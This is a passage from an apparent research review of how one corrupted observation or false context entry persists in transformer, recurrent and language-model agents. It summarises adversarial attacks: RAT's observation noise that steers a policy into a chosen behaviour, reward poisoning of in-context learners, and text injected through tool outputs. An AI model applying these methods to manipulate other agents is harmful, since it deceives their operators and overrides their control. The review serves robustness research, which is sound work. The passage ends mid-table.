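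Xu and colleagues also varied the length of the history, keeping the number of transformer blocks at three. Longer histories improved performance on the kitchen tasks but not on the running tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because rewards in the kitchen tasks are rare, so the return-to-go provides little information about what to do next and the policy has to rely on its history.

The corruption was again in the training records, so this result doesn't show how long an error lasts either. A longer window at run time gave the policy additional correct observations to read, and no false ones. Changing K also changes what the network learns during training, and the kitchen tasks may need more history with or without corruption. A shorter window had already hurt performance in the Atari games, and this result shows that it still does on some tasks when the training data is corrupted.

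### Observations that go missing

Lost observations, like the blanked-out screens in Hausknecht and Stone's test, are easier to handle than false ones. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, studied a remote-controlled robot whose connection drops observations at random. The program then repeats the last observation it received, which soon becomes false because the robot keeps moving. With each observation, their version of the decision transformer, DeFog, also receives the number of steps since the last real one.

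For the running tasks, they hid 50% to 90% of the recorded observations during training and used a window of 20 steps. They then retrained two small parts of the network, the step-count encoder and the action predictor, usually with at least as many observations hidden. On expert data for a two-legged walker, the policy's score barely fell when the connection lost 80% of the observations. At that rate, a full window holds on average four real observations and sixteen repeats. The plain decision transformer's score was close to zero once more than 67% of the observations were lost.

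Pictures from individual runs suggest how DeFog uses its window. With 90% of observations lost, a simulated cheetah kept running correctly on an observation 8 steps old. When a new one arrived, it adapted at once, although the stale copies were still in its window. In a more extreme run, the cheetah received only the first observation and ran smoothly for more than 24 steps. By the end, its window contained only copies of that observation, equally old return-to-go values, and its own past actions. Those actions presumably maintained the rhythm of its stride.

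This suggests that attention can discount old false entries almost immediately, at least when a label marks which entries are stale, as it did for DeFog. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed the step count, and also when they gave the same information less directly, through the time stamp of the last real observation. The robot's false reading of 4 metres has no such label. Training for lost observations also doesn't seem to help much with noisy ones. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on corrupted records, DeFog averaged 38.1, below the plain decision transformer's 45.1.

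In the standard decision transformer loop, one misread reward leaves every later return-to-go wrong until the episode ends. In the DeFog setup, Hu and colleagues instead have the robot send its total reward so far with each observation, a method that would be useful more widely. If one total is lost or wrong, the next correct one restores the current return-to-go, and the wrong value drops out of the window after K steps.

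### An attack that chooses the behaviour

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks a policy to make it do something specific, whereas most attacks try to lower the reward. It first trains an "intention policy" to perform the desired behaviour, using comparisons between pairs of short recordings, made by a program in place of a human judge. It then trains an adversary, a network that adds a small, bounded amount of noise to each observation, to bring the victim's action probabilities close to those of the intention policy. A third component learns which states matter most for the attack and gives them more weight in the adversary's training.

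Two of the victims were publicly available decision transformers trained on expert data. Under attack, the simulated cheetah ran backwards and did a kind of push-up, while the walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance. The paper shows these four behaviours in pictures and videos but gives no success rates for them. The success rates it does report, 72.5% to 99% over sixteen robot-arm tests, are for victims that act on the current observation alone.

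The experiment shows that an adversary who controls every observation can take over a decision transformer, but it provides little evidence about what one false observation can do. The paper's theory also assumes that the victim responds only to the current observation. A decision transformer also responds to the adversary's earlier noise, which is still in its window, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that noise from the effect of the current observation.

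An attacker could exploit this by planning its noise over time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer as the attacker. The transformer reads recent states and its own earlier perturbations before choosing noise for the current state, and it beat earlier reward-guided attacks by about 3%. If the victim has a context window, such an attacker could in principle take into account the false entries it has already added to that window.

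### Poisoned rewards in a context the policy learns from

In-context reinforcement learning trains a transformer on many tasks, then gives it a new one with its weights fixed. The transformer improves at the new task by using the growing record of actions and rewards in its context window. A false reward in that record can mislead it about which actions are good.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, tested this on a simple problem with five options, known as arms. Each arm pays a noisy reward with a fixed average between 0 and 1, and the policy makes 500 choices. The context holds all 500 steps, so a false reward at step 10 is part of the input to the remaining 490 decisions. Their attacker alters the reward at 40% of steps by adding a fixed amount for each arm, with a budget of 3 on the combined size of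 the five amounts. (They contrast this with the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, whose adversary takes actions and does not corrupt observations.)

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. The undefended transformer's regret rose from 11.5 without an attack to 59.4 under an attack trained against it. Regret rose from 8.7 to 94.3 for Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, and from 15.8 to 82.5 for a method designed for corrupted rewards.

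The attack works on any method that averages rewards. Subtracting 2 from the best arm's reward on 40% of tries lowers that arm's average by 0.8, which is usually enough to make it look like the worst arm.

As a defence, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the transformer and the attacker against each other for 20 rounds, with the transformer learning to identify the best arm from a poisoned record. After this training, its regret was 24.2 under attack and 13.0 without an attack. The false rewards stayed in the context until the end of the episode, but the network had learned to work around most of them, even though no labels marked which rewards were false. A corrupted entry can therefore stay in the window without continuing to do much harm.

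The protection from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used in training. Sasnauskas and colleagues built an adaptive attacker, which reads the history of the episode before choosing each false reward. Under this attacker, the transformer trained against fixed amounts had a regret of 88.1, not much better than the undefended one's 97.9. Training against the adaptive attacker reduced the regret to 37.1, but raised it to 21.3 when there was no attack. Under a cruder attack, with amounts drawn at random, the transformer trained against fixed amounts did worse than the undefended one, with a regret of 45.4 compared with 27.2.

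The pattern was milder in a small grid world with 200-step episodes, where the score is the reward collected. Against trained attackers, the defended transformer scored between 239 and 269, and the undefended one scored between 140 and 215. Without an attack, the defended transformer scored 266 and the undefended one scored 302.

These experiments come closer to testing persistence than the ones with noisy observations, because a false reward can do harm only through the context. It doesn't change the true reward at that step and affects only the policy's later choices. However, about 200 of the 500 rewards in an episode are false, so the results don't show how much any one of them contributes or how its influence changes with age.

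### One edited frame

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, an interpretability paper, comes closest to testing a single corrupted observation. It examines the internals of a small decision transformer in a grid world. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks four steps down a corridor, and then has to turn left or right towards the matching object. On the best route, it sees the first object only in the first frame, which is still in the context window when it has to turn.

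The experiment edits that first frame and leaves the rest of the record alone. It then measures how much the network prefers left over right at the turn, four steps later. Swapping the key for a ball, or the reverse, usually reversed the preference. (The exception was one arrangement of the two objects at the end of the corridor, when the requested return was high.)

A second kind of edit left the true object in place and added decoys. The network represents a frame as a sum of vectors, one for each feature of each square, such as "key at this position". One direction in the space of these vectors separates keys from balls at several positions where the first object might appear. If the true object was a key, adding two balls at other such positions should therefore push the sum towards "ball", and it did. Two decoys typically produced 80% to 90% of the effect of swapping the object itself,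 and 92% at best. A single decoy produced about half the effect of two in some cases and almost none in others.

One false observation can determine an action four steps later, even when the truth is visible in the same frame. Because the record of the steps in between is fixed, the effect must come from memory. But the task is close to a worst case because, as in the T-Maze, no later frame repeats the cue. The experiment also tests only one decision and one window length.

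### An experiment that would isolate persistence

None of the studies described here corrupts one observation and then tracks the policy's later actions for different values of K. This experiment would take fairly few resources, because its main part needs only trained networks and recorded runs.

An experiment on window length would start with decision transformers trained on the same records with windows of K = 5, 20 and 100 steps, using several random seeds for each. Separately trained networks differ in more than their window, so the experimenter should also train one network on stretches of varying length and cut its window to 5, 20 or 100 steps at run time. An engineer can use the first comparison to choose K, and the second shows the effect of the window itself.

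The experiments need at least two tasks. In one, such as the simulated walker, later observations should reveal most of the information that the corruption distorted. The other should have a single cue, like the key-and-ball task with a longer corridor. For that task, the comparison should include only windows long enough to still contain the cue when the agent reaches the turn, since a policy with a shorter window fails with or without corruption.

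The main measurement would go like this:

1. Record a clean run and choose a step t by which even the longest window is full.
2. Change the observation at step t by a set amount, such as one standard deviation, and leave the rest of the record as it is.
3. Give the network the clean record and the edited one at each step from t to t + K, and measure the distance between the two actions it outputs.
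4. Repeat this for many runs and starting steps, first with random changes and then with changes chosen by a search program to make the later distances as large as possible.

The recorded actions don't change, so any difference at a later step comes from the network processing the false observation again. If the network recomputes everything from its window, the difference at step t + K should be exactly zero, which provides a check on the software.

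Adding up the differences from step t + 1 to step t + K − 1 gives one number for each K, and simple kinds of policy predict very different values for it. The table assumes that the action is a weighted average of the readings in the window, and gives the total in multiples of the original error. The softmax row uses the earlier example of a false reading that outscores the others by 5. (These are original calculations.)

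| How the policy weights its readings | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest reading only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Softmax, false reading scores 5 higher | 3.9 | 16.8 | 59.4 |

If trained networks behave like the first row, persistence is a minor problem and long windows are fairly safe, but if they behave like the third, a single error does more total damage with every increase in K. A real network could well behave like the first row under ordinary noise and like the third under a change that the search program found, so the experiment needs to test both kinds of corruption.

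A second stage would execute the policy's own actions after step t, so that its altered actions enter the window and move the robot. The three-run test described earlier would then separate the harm done through memory from the harm already done in the environment. The experimenter could also attach a DeFog-style label to the false observation a few steps after it arrives, to test whether the policy can use a late fault report. Recurrent policies could be tested the same way, but without the zero check at t + K.

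The search would also help test certificates. The largest change it finds at any later step is a lower bound on the worst case for that network. If a per-decision certificate gives a smaller upper bound under the same limits on the corruption, either the proof or its model of the window is wrong.

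## Experiments that swap attention for a recurrent mechanism

An experimenter can test whether attention itself prolongs the effect of a false entry by replacing attention with a recurrent mechanism and keeping the rest of the system as similar as possible. This is fairly easy with public language models because two families, Pythia and Mamba, were trained on the same text and come in similar sizes. Pythia models are transformers, while Mamba models are state-space models, a modern type of recurrent network with a fixed-size state. For each new token, a Mamba layer multiplies every number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds information from the token. The factors depend on the token, so the layer can learn to keep its state through filler and overwrite it when something relevant arrives.

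### A planted falsehood in matched language models

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models, ranging from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share training text, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and approximate size. The test used 111 facts: 56 national capitals, 16 currencies, 15 authors of well-known books, 12 chemical symbols, 9 painters and 3 facts about planets.

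Each model answered nine prompts about each fact. One prompt contained only the question, to record the model's own answer. Six included a false version of the fact, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true lines. The false line came at the start, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines. The last two included the true version in the middle of the text, one at each length.

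Each model was tested on 666 items with a planted false line. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of them and Mamba on 566. Pythia repeated it on 90 items where Mamba did not, and the reverse happened on 6. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model repeated the falsehood. It omits the smallest pair of models, which often failed to read the planted line even when it was true.

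| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, 9 lines | Pythia, 31 lines | Mamba, 9 lines | Mamba, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 99.4 | 94.6 | 77.5 | 50.8 |
| 1B / 790M | 98.8 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 70.9 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 98.2 | 96.4 | 26.4 | 29.4 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 99.7 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 76.3 |

In the largest pair, the longer text lowered the rate at which Mamba repeated the falsehood from 93.7% to 76.3%, while Pythia's rate stayed above 95%. The 1.4B Mamba model repeated far fewer falsehoods than the smaller and larger Mamba models, and slightly more in the longer text than in the shorter one. If the state-space mechanism alone set the rate, the rate should change more smoothly with size, so something about the individual training runs probably matters too. The high rate is not peculiar to Pythia, since four attention models from other families repeated the falsehood on 98.8% or more of the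 31-line items.

The position results are harder to explain by forgetting. In the 31-line texts, the 2.8B Mamba model repeated the falsehood on 79.3% of items when it came first, 63.1% when it was in the middle and 86.5% when it came last. The corresponding figures for Pythia were 94.6%, 93.7% and 98.2%. If Mamba lost old lines at a steady rate, the falsehood should have had the least effect when it came first, thirty lines before the end, rather than in the middle.

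Sadi and colleagues also tested whether Mamba repeated fewer falsehoods because it had learned more of the facts, or because it had failed to process the planted line. On the 31-line items about facts that both 2.8B models had learned, Pythia still repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods and Mamba repeated 210. To check whether Mamba processed the line, they used true lines about facts that a model hadn't learned, so that the text was the only source of the answer. With 31 lines, the 2.8B Mamba model got 7 of 8 right and the 790M model got 14 of 14.

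The reading check is the weaker of the two because the larger Mamba models could already recall nearly all the facts, which left few to test. The 370M model, which could not recall as many, got only 43 of 57 right, compared with 68 of 70 for the matching Pythia model. Sadi and colleagues also say they can't exclude the possibility that a model reads a line less well when it contradicts something the model has learned.

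The type of fact mattered much more for Mamba than for Pythia. Across the four larger pairs, with 31 lines, the Mamba models repeated 35% of falsehoods about authors and 37% of those about chemical symbols, but 67% of those about capitals and planets. Pythia's rate was between 83% and 99% for every type. Mamba seems to repeat falsehoods least often where training has tied the answer closely to its subject, as with gold and Au.

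These results are hard to read as a measure of safety, because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the text. The question was what the capital of Australia was "according to the text", so the right answer was Sydney. Pythia gave that answer almost every time, while Mamba often answered from its stored knowledge instead. Mamba's behaviour would help an agent that reads a false claim about a famous fact, but the corridor robot has no stored knowledge of where today's obstacle is. Relying on training over input can't protect the robot from the false reading of 4 metres, and might make it ignore a true reading of 1 metre.

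### Replacing a model's first wrong fact

A language model also adds errors to its own context. In a second study, which kept attention in place, Sadi and colleagues tested the effect of correcting such an error, a correction much like the one in the repaired run of the three-run test described earlier. They used three models trained to follow instructions and 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue from there.

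The share of answers with at least one further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Two controls count against the obvious explanation that the model knew the correct fact but kept to its own early mistake. When the experimenters inserted a different wrong fact, 60.8% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference well within chance. When asked for the fact in a fresh prompt, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases.

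So the repair helped, but apparently not because it was true. Perhaps any replacement breaks the chain of claims built on the original error. Some of the later errors may also have been unrelated fabrications that the model happened to make less often after a new beginning. The questions were obscure, and a model that knows the answer could behave differently.

The same control would improve the three-run test. A fourth run could change the robot's false reading of 4 metres to another false value. If the robot recovered as well in that run as in the repaired one, the benefit would have come from disturbing its memory, not from correcting the reading.

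### Early and late corruption in a sequence of pixels

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a state-space layer whose factors all lie strictly between 0 and 1, an input's influence on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between them. This is the same contraction property, for a layer whose factors depend on its input. The largest factor sets the rate, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee fast forgetting. If the largest factor is 0.999, the bound takes about 693 steps to halve (original calculation).

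Their experiment used small pictures in ten classes. They fed each picture to the network as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, followed by one extra token from which the network predicted the class. They then added random noise to the first or last 32 or 96 pixels. They group H3 and RWKV, two other recurrent designs, with Mamba. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly.

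| Network | No noise | First 32 | Last 32 | First 96 | Last 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 43.1 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 | 46.0 | 13.8 |
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 | 64.7 | 9.8 |

Noise in the last 32 pixels, a single row of the picture, brought Mamba's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. The same noise at the start lowered it by less than two percentage points. The transformer lost more accuracy from early noise than from late noise, which Wang, Cai and colleagues link to a known tendency of transformers to gather information in the first tokens. However, the recurrent designs differ a lot from one another. Like Mamba, H3 lost more accuracy from late noise, but it was more accurate than the transformer in every column of the results table.

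For a recurrent policy, this pattern would make a false reading most harmful on arrival and less harmful afterwards. If a sliding-window policy shared the transformer's sensitivity to early tokens, a false reading might regain influence just before it leaves the window. The robot's false reading, for example, starts as the newest of twenty entries and becomes the oldest at step 29. The picture experiment can't test this, because its sequences don't slide.

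In a language-model agent, the earliest tokens are usually the developer's instructions, and the latest are often tool outputs that an attacker can influence. Wang, Cai and colleagues warn that state-space language models may therefore be easier to subvert with text at the end of the input. They tested corruption only on images, so their warning about language models is a prediction. It is also in tension with the planted-falsehood results, in which Mamba was less easily misled than Pythia even when the false line came last.

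### What resistance costs in recall

The same study tested retrieval in two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, one based on Mamba and the other the transformer Mistral. The experimenters hid a statement in a long document and asked each model to find it. Mistral did about equally well wherever the statement was, while the Mamba model did worse when the statement was near the beginning.

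The hidden statements contained deliberate factual errors so that the models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Not reporting such a statement counted as a failure in this test, but it would have counted as resistance in the planted-falsehood experiment. At least some of Mamba's apparent robustness may therefore be poor recall.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) shows why exact recall requires a large recurrent state. In its lookup task, each item arrives with one of R labels, and when a label returns, the model must retrieve the last item that had it. Attention keeps all the items and can find the right one by comparing label vectors, whose length only needs to be proportional to log R. A state-space model has to hold the candidates separately in its state, whose size must be roughly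 proportional to R. In experiments with two-layer networks, as R rose from 8 to 128, the width a transformer needed to do well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width needed by Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, grew rapidly.

Arda and colleagues also found that trained single-layer transformers weighted past evidence fairly evenly, while Mamba-2 gave older evidence exponentially less weight, whichever weighting the task called for. These weightings are close to the plain and running averages in the earlier robot example. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's excess error when the task called for even weights, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's when it called for decaying ones. Starting training from a different point largely removed both gaps, so training can overcome these tendencies.

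Wang, Cai and colleagues improve recall in state-space models by fixing one of the layer's factors at exactly 1, so that part of the state never decays. On a test with 256 stored pairs, this raised the accuracy of a two-layer Mamba model from 36.0% to 56.4%. With another factor also fixed at 0, a four-layer model reached 81.6%. But a factor of 1 also preserves any false information that enters that part of the state. They didn't repeat the noise experiment on the modified networks, which would have shown whether the better memory made early corruption more harmful.

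### Transformers that recover from corrupted prompts

False entries need not do more damage to a network with better recall if the network can use the rest of its context to counteract them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences. At test time, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or other numbers, leaving the correct next number unchanged. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, the ten-layer network still got about half the answers right.

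To see where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck copied internal values from a clean run into the corrupted run at chosen positions and measured the change in the correct answer's score. In the first layer, copying at a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of copying at a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at clean positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect came from copying at the position where the network makes its prediction. The effects of a false number, and of any repair, therefore move to other positions quite early in the network. This fits the earlier finding that deleting an entry from a cache can leave its information behind.

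After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, the network could tolerate 90% corruption, up from 40%, while keeping 50% accuracy. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but training with 90% corruption cut it to 60.0%.

Five ordinary language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, also answered some questions correctly after the experimenters deleted, replaced or misspelled words. Their accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased, and it fell most on factual questions about a passage. A simple classifier using only the first layer's output could partly predict the failures. The 10% of inputs it rated riskiest contained between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model. An agent could use a warning like this to ask for a second reading before it acts.

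These results are consistent with Pythia's near-total acceptance of planted falsehoods, because the two tasks offer different evidence. A long arithmetic sequence repeats its rule many times, so the correct numbers can outweigh the false ones. In the planted-falsehood test, no other line mentioned the capital of Australia, so nothing in the context contradicted the false line, just as nothing contradicts a false cue in a T-Maze.

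Recurrent networks may be as good as transformers at using clean examples to outweigh corrupted ones. Garg and Beck didn't test any recurrent networks, but *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) cites earlier work in which Mamba beat transformers of similar size at regression from examples, some of which were corrupted.

### Recurrent policies in partially observed control

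All the experiments above use a fixed input and score the model's answer, whereas an agent's mistakes affect what it observes next. Most studies that compare memory designs inside acting policies hide information instead of falsifying it. The planted-falsehood study, which has the best-matched comparison, is also limited to models of at most 3 billion parameters that were not trained to follow instructions.

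*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared policies that used a GPT-type transformer, an LSTM, or a linear recurrent unit (LRU), whose state update is a multiplication and an addition. Each of the eight simulated control tasks used one of four bodies (an ant, a cheetah, a hopper or a walker) and gave the policy either only positions or only velocities. The average scores were 39.3 for GPT, 74.6 for the LSTM and 88.2 for the LRU. The LRU beat GPT on all eight tasks. According to the paper's text, the LSTM did too, but in its table of scores the LSTM is ahead on only five. The three designs performed about equally well when the policies received full observations, so the gap came from the missing information.

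The ranking from the walking-robot tasks did not hold in tasks that depend on remembering one early cue, including a T-Maze. In the T-Maze, GPT and the LRU did about equally well, and the LSTM did much worse than both.

Part of Lu and colleagues' argument also applies to corruption. They use a known bound on softmax transformers: if one of n inputs changes, the final output changes by at most a constant times the size of the input change, divided by n. They treat this as a weakness. For example, if a policy must report whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s, one extra 1 reverses the answer however long the sequence is, but it hardly affects the transformer's output when the sequence is long enough. A recurrent network needs only two states to solve this task exactly.

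A corrupted observation reverses the advantage. If a sensor misreads one 0 as a 1, the two-state network gives the wrong answer from then on, until a second misreading cancels the first. The transformer's output would hardly change. But the division by n gives little protection in practice, because the constant depends on the trained weights and can be very large. In the earlier softmax example, where the false reading outscored the others by 5, its weight would fall to 1% only in a window of about 14,700 entries (original calculation).

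In later comparisons, recurrent policies have mostly still performed best, but by smaller margins. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) tested several designs on five Atari games and found the LSTM best, with transformers and Mamba only marginally worse, though it notes that more tuning might help the other designs. *RLBenchNet* (2025) cites earlier evidence that well-tuned recurrent networks can beat a more elaborate transformer on memory tasks with no fixed end.

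*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well policies replace old information, which an agent must do when a correct observation follows a false one. The task connects several T-Mazes in a row, with a new cue in each corridor that cancels the previous one. With ten corridors of random length up to 10, the LSTM policy succeeded every time and the transformer policy 1% of the time.

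This is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because the transformer policy had barely learned the task even when there was nothing to replace. With a single corridor, it succeeded only 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In the easiest version of another task, which also needed no replacement, the transformer succeeded every time and the LSTM only 52% of the time. Both failed completely at the harder versions. *ALER* (2026), which builds on this work, treats keeping a memory, replacing it and combining it with new evidence as separate abilities, so a single "memory" score may not show the one that matters after a corruption.

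The recurrent part of a policy may not need training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left it at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. These policies matched fully trained ones on a wide range of tasks and could recall information over hundreds of steps. In the frozen LRU, the random starting values determine how fast old information fades from the state, regardless of what the task requires.

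Wang, He and Jin also point out that a network's output can forget the starting state even if the state never does. In their example, the state holds two numbers. One loses half of its old value at each step, while the other can keep its starting value forever. If the output layer reads only the number that fades, the output forgets. This would make a certificate easier to obtain, since a proof would need contraction only in the parts of the state that can affect the action.

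*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that old observations persist in acting policies. The researchers trained policies with seven memory designs, including a transformer, on simple video games. In some versions of the games, the current screen contained everything the policy needed, so older screens should have had no influence. Older screens still affected the policy's estimates of future reward in all seven designs.

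They then added noise to one past screen in a recorded run. In a policy with an LRU memory, the noise changed the estimated values of actions, and the preferred action, well after the noisy screen. In a separate test, they shuffled the first few screens of a run without altering the screens themselves. This also disturbed later decisions, both in LRU policies and in a transformer policy that balanced a pole.

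A recurrent state did not reliably clear one bad observation, even when remembering it did not help with the task. The experiment doesn't establish which design recovers faster, and Wang, He and colleagues warn against ranking memory designs by total reward. Two of their recurrent designs had almost identical average scores, 0.469 and 0.471. One design's score fell less when the game hid information, but it was lower than the other's when the game hid nothing.

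## Experiments and run records from language-model agents

A language-model agent reads its own past answers at every step, so one wrong answer may cause others. Ordinary runs can't show how often this happens, because long transcripts, hard tasks and frequent errors tend to occur together. An experimenter has to insert errors into a transcript and compare the agent's later answers with those it gives when the transcript has no inserted errors.

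### Errors in a model's own answers

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task whose steps are all easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The main tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

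All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The error rate rose as the runs went on. A constant rate of about 5% per turn would also have left fewer than half of the runs free of mistakes (original calculation).

The rise has two likely causes. Models may use long transcripts less well, whatever the transcripts contain, or errors in a transcript may lead a model to make more errors, an effect called self-conditioning. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every past answer is right, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors,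 because the length stays the same.

Under the scoring rule, an answer counts as correct if it differs from the last reported total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise one early slip would make every later total wrong, and accuracy would fall even if the model made no further mistakes.

Both effects appeared. With a repaired history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, even in the three largest models. Making models bigger therefore solved the length problem, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. One plausible reason is that language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong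 sums may be another wrong sum.

Earlier wrong answers did not affect thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when all their past answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards completing the task over producing a likely continuation of the text. They also note that the software deletes each turn's reasoning before the next turn, which may weaken the influence of earlier turns. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

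Simpler remedies helped less. Ordinary models prompted to think step by step still self-conditioned. Prompting the Gemma models to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply.

Self-conditioning may therefore be a small problem for agents that reason before they act, as many now do. But in the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the earlier words are still in the transcript, so such a model can work out the true total without relying on any past answer. The corridor robot can't correct its error this way because it has no second copy of the distance it misread at step 10.

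Sinha and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 12B performed better when a sliding window limited it to its most recent turns, and that shorter windows helped more. A shorter window reduces both the number of past errors in the context and the context's length, so this test doesn't separate their effects. The window also works only because the task needs no long memory, since the last total and the next word are enough. In a T-Maze, the same window would delete the early cue that the agent needs later.

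The window doesn't remove an error from the running total, which carries it forward just as the decision transformer's return-to-go does. The scoring rule is right for measuring new errors, but it doesn't count this old one.

### One false number in a counter

A follow-up from October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), directly tested the effect of a single false entry. Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, received 400 records, one per message. Each record has a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model should answer with a counter that goes up by one each time, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model should report a duplicate instead.

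Scoring these parts separately showed that only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. Over 20 runs, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps. The error rate for processing the current record (the code and the sum) stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model was no worse than before at spotting repeats 5 or 40 steps apart. Most late errors were missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps back and false alarms, which rose from 1 before step 200 to 39 after it.

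Self-conditioning doesn't fully explain this rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the transcript, duplicate errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though eight errors are not much evidence.

Serval tested the effect of a single false entry by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers, from around step 100, and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. When Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In a second version, Serval put an accurate reminder of the last correct count before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

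The transcript contained good evidence of the error, since the count jumped by 11 after about a hundred correct counts. The model still continued from the latest value. This is partly because the task is to carry the previous value forward, so adding one to a false count is close to following instructions. The error stayed the same size, and it would have persisted with any window long enough to include the previous answer.

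Serval also tested reminders under continuous disturbance. A block of irrelevant text before each message broke the counter in all 20 of the 400-step runs but had no detectable effect on processing the current record. The table shows the results of 200-step runs in which Serval added something to that block.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error (of 20) | Answers with a wrong counter |
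|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Correct count before each message | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 19 | 43% |
| Correct count once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |

In the last row, the reminder permanently fixed the counter in only 4 of the 15 runs that needed it. Another 4 recovered and later relapsed, 5 never recovered, one recovered very briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. A single correction is often not enough to overcome a transcript full of wrong counts. The reminders were always right because the experimenter's program kept the true count. A deployed agent would need a similarly trusted source.

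### One false observation in an acting agent

The model's answers in these tasks don't change what it sees next. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted one observation in an agent whose actions do affect what it sees next. The agent, built on Qwen3-14B, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home controlled by text commands. They first recorded a normal run of each task. In a new run, once the agent had taken a quarter as many actions as in the normal run, the software either replaced the current observation with one from one or two actions earlier or removed its content. The corruption didn't change the simulated home.

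The agent succeeded on 61 of 75 test tasks when the observation was correct, 54 when it was missing, 51 when it was one action out of date and 45 when it was two actions out of date. As in the experiments with lost frames, a missing observation did less harm than a false one. These totals combine the effect of the false entry in the transcript with the effect of the wrong actions it caused.

Xiao and colleagues then tested a simple form of recovery called a refresh, in which the software issues a "look" command and adds the current observation to the transcript. At 0, 1, 2 or 4 actions after the corruption, they continued each run twice from the same state, once with a refresh and once without. Both continuations had the same history and model, and the model always produced its most likely output, so any difference in the result comes from the refresh. A rescue is a task that fails without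 the refresh and succeeds with it, while a harm is the reverse.

The table gives counts for observations that were two actions out of date and for correct ones. The rows cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show a trend over time.

| Delay in actions | Tasks | Outdated observation | Correct observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 17 rescues, 10 harms | 2 rescues, 6 harms |
| 1 | 93 | 15 rescues, 4 harms | 0 rescues, 6 harms |
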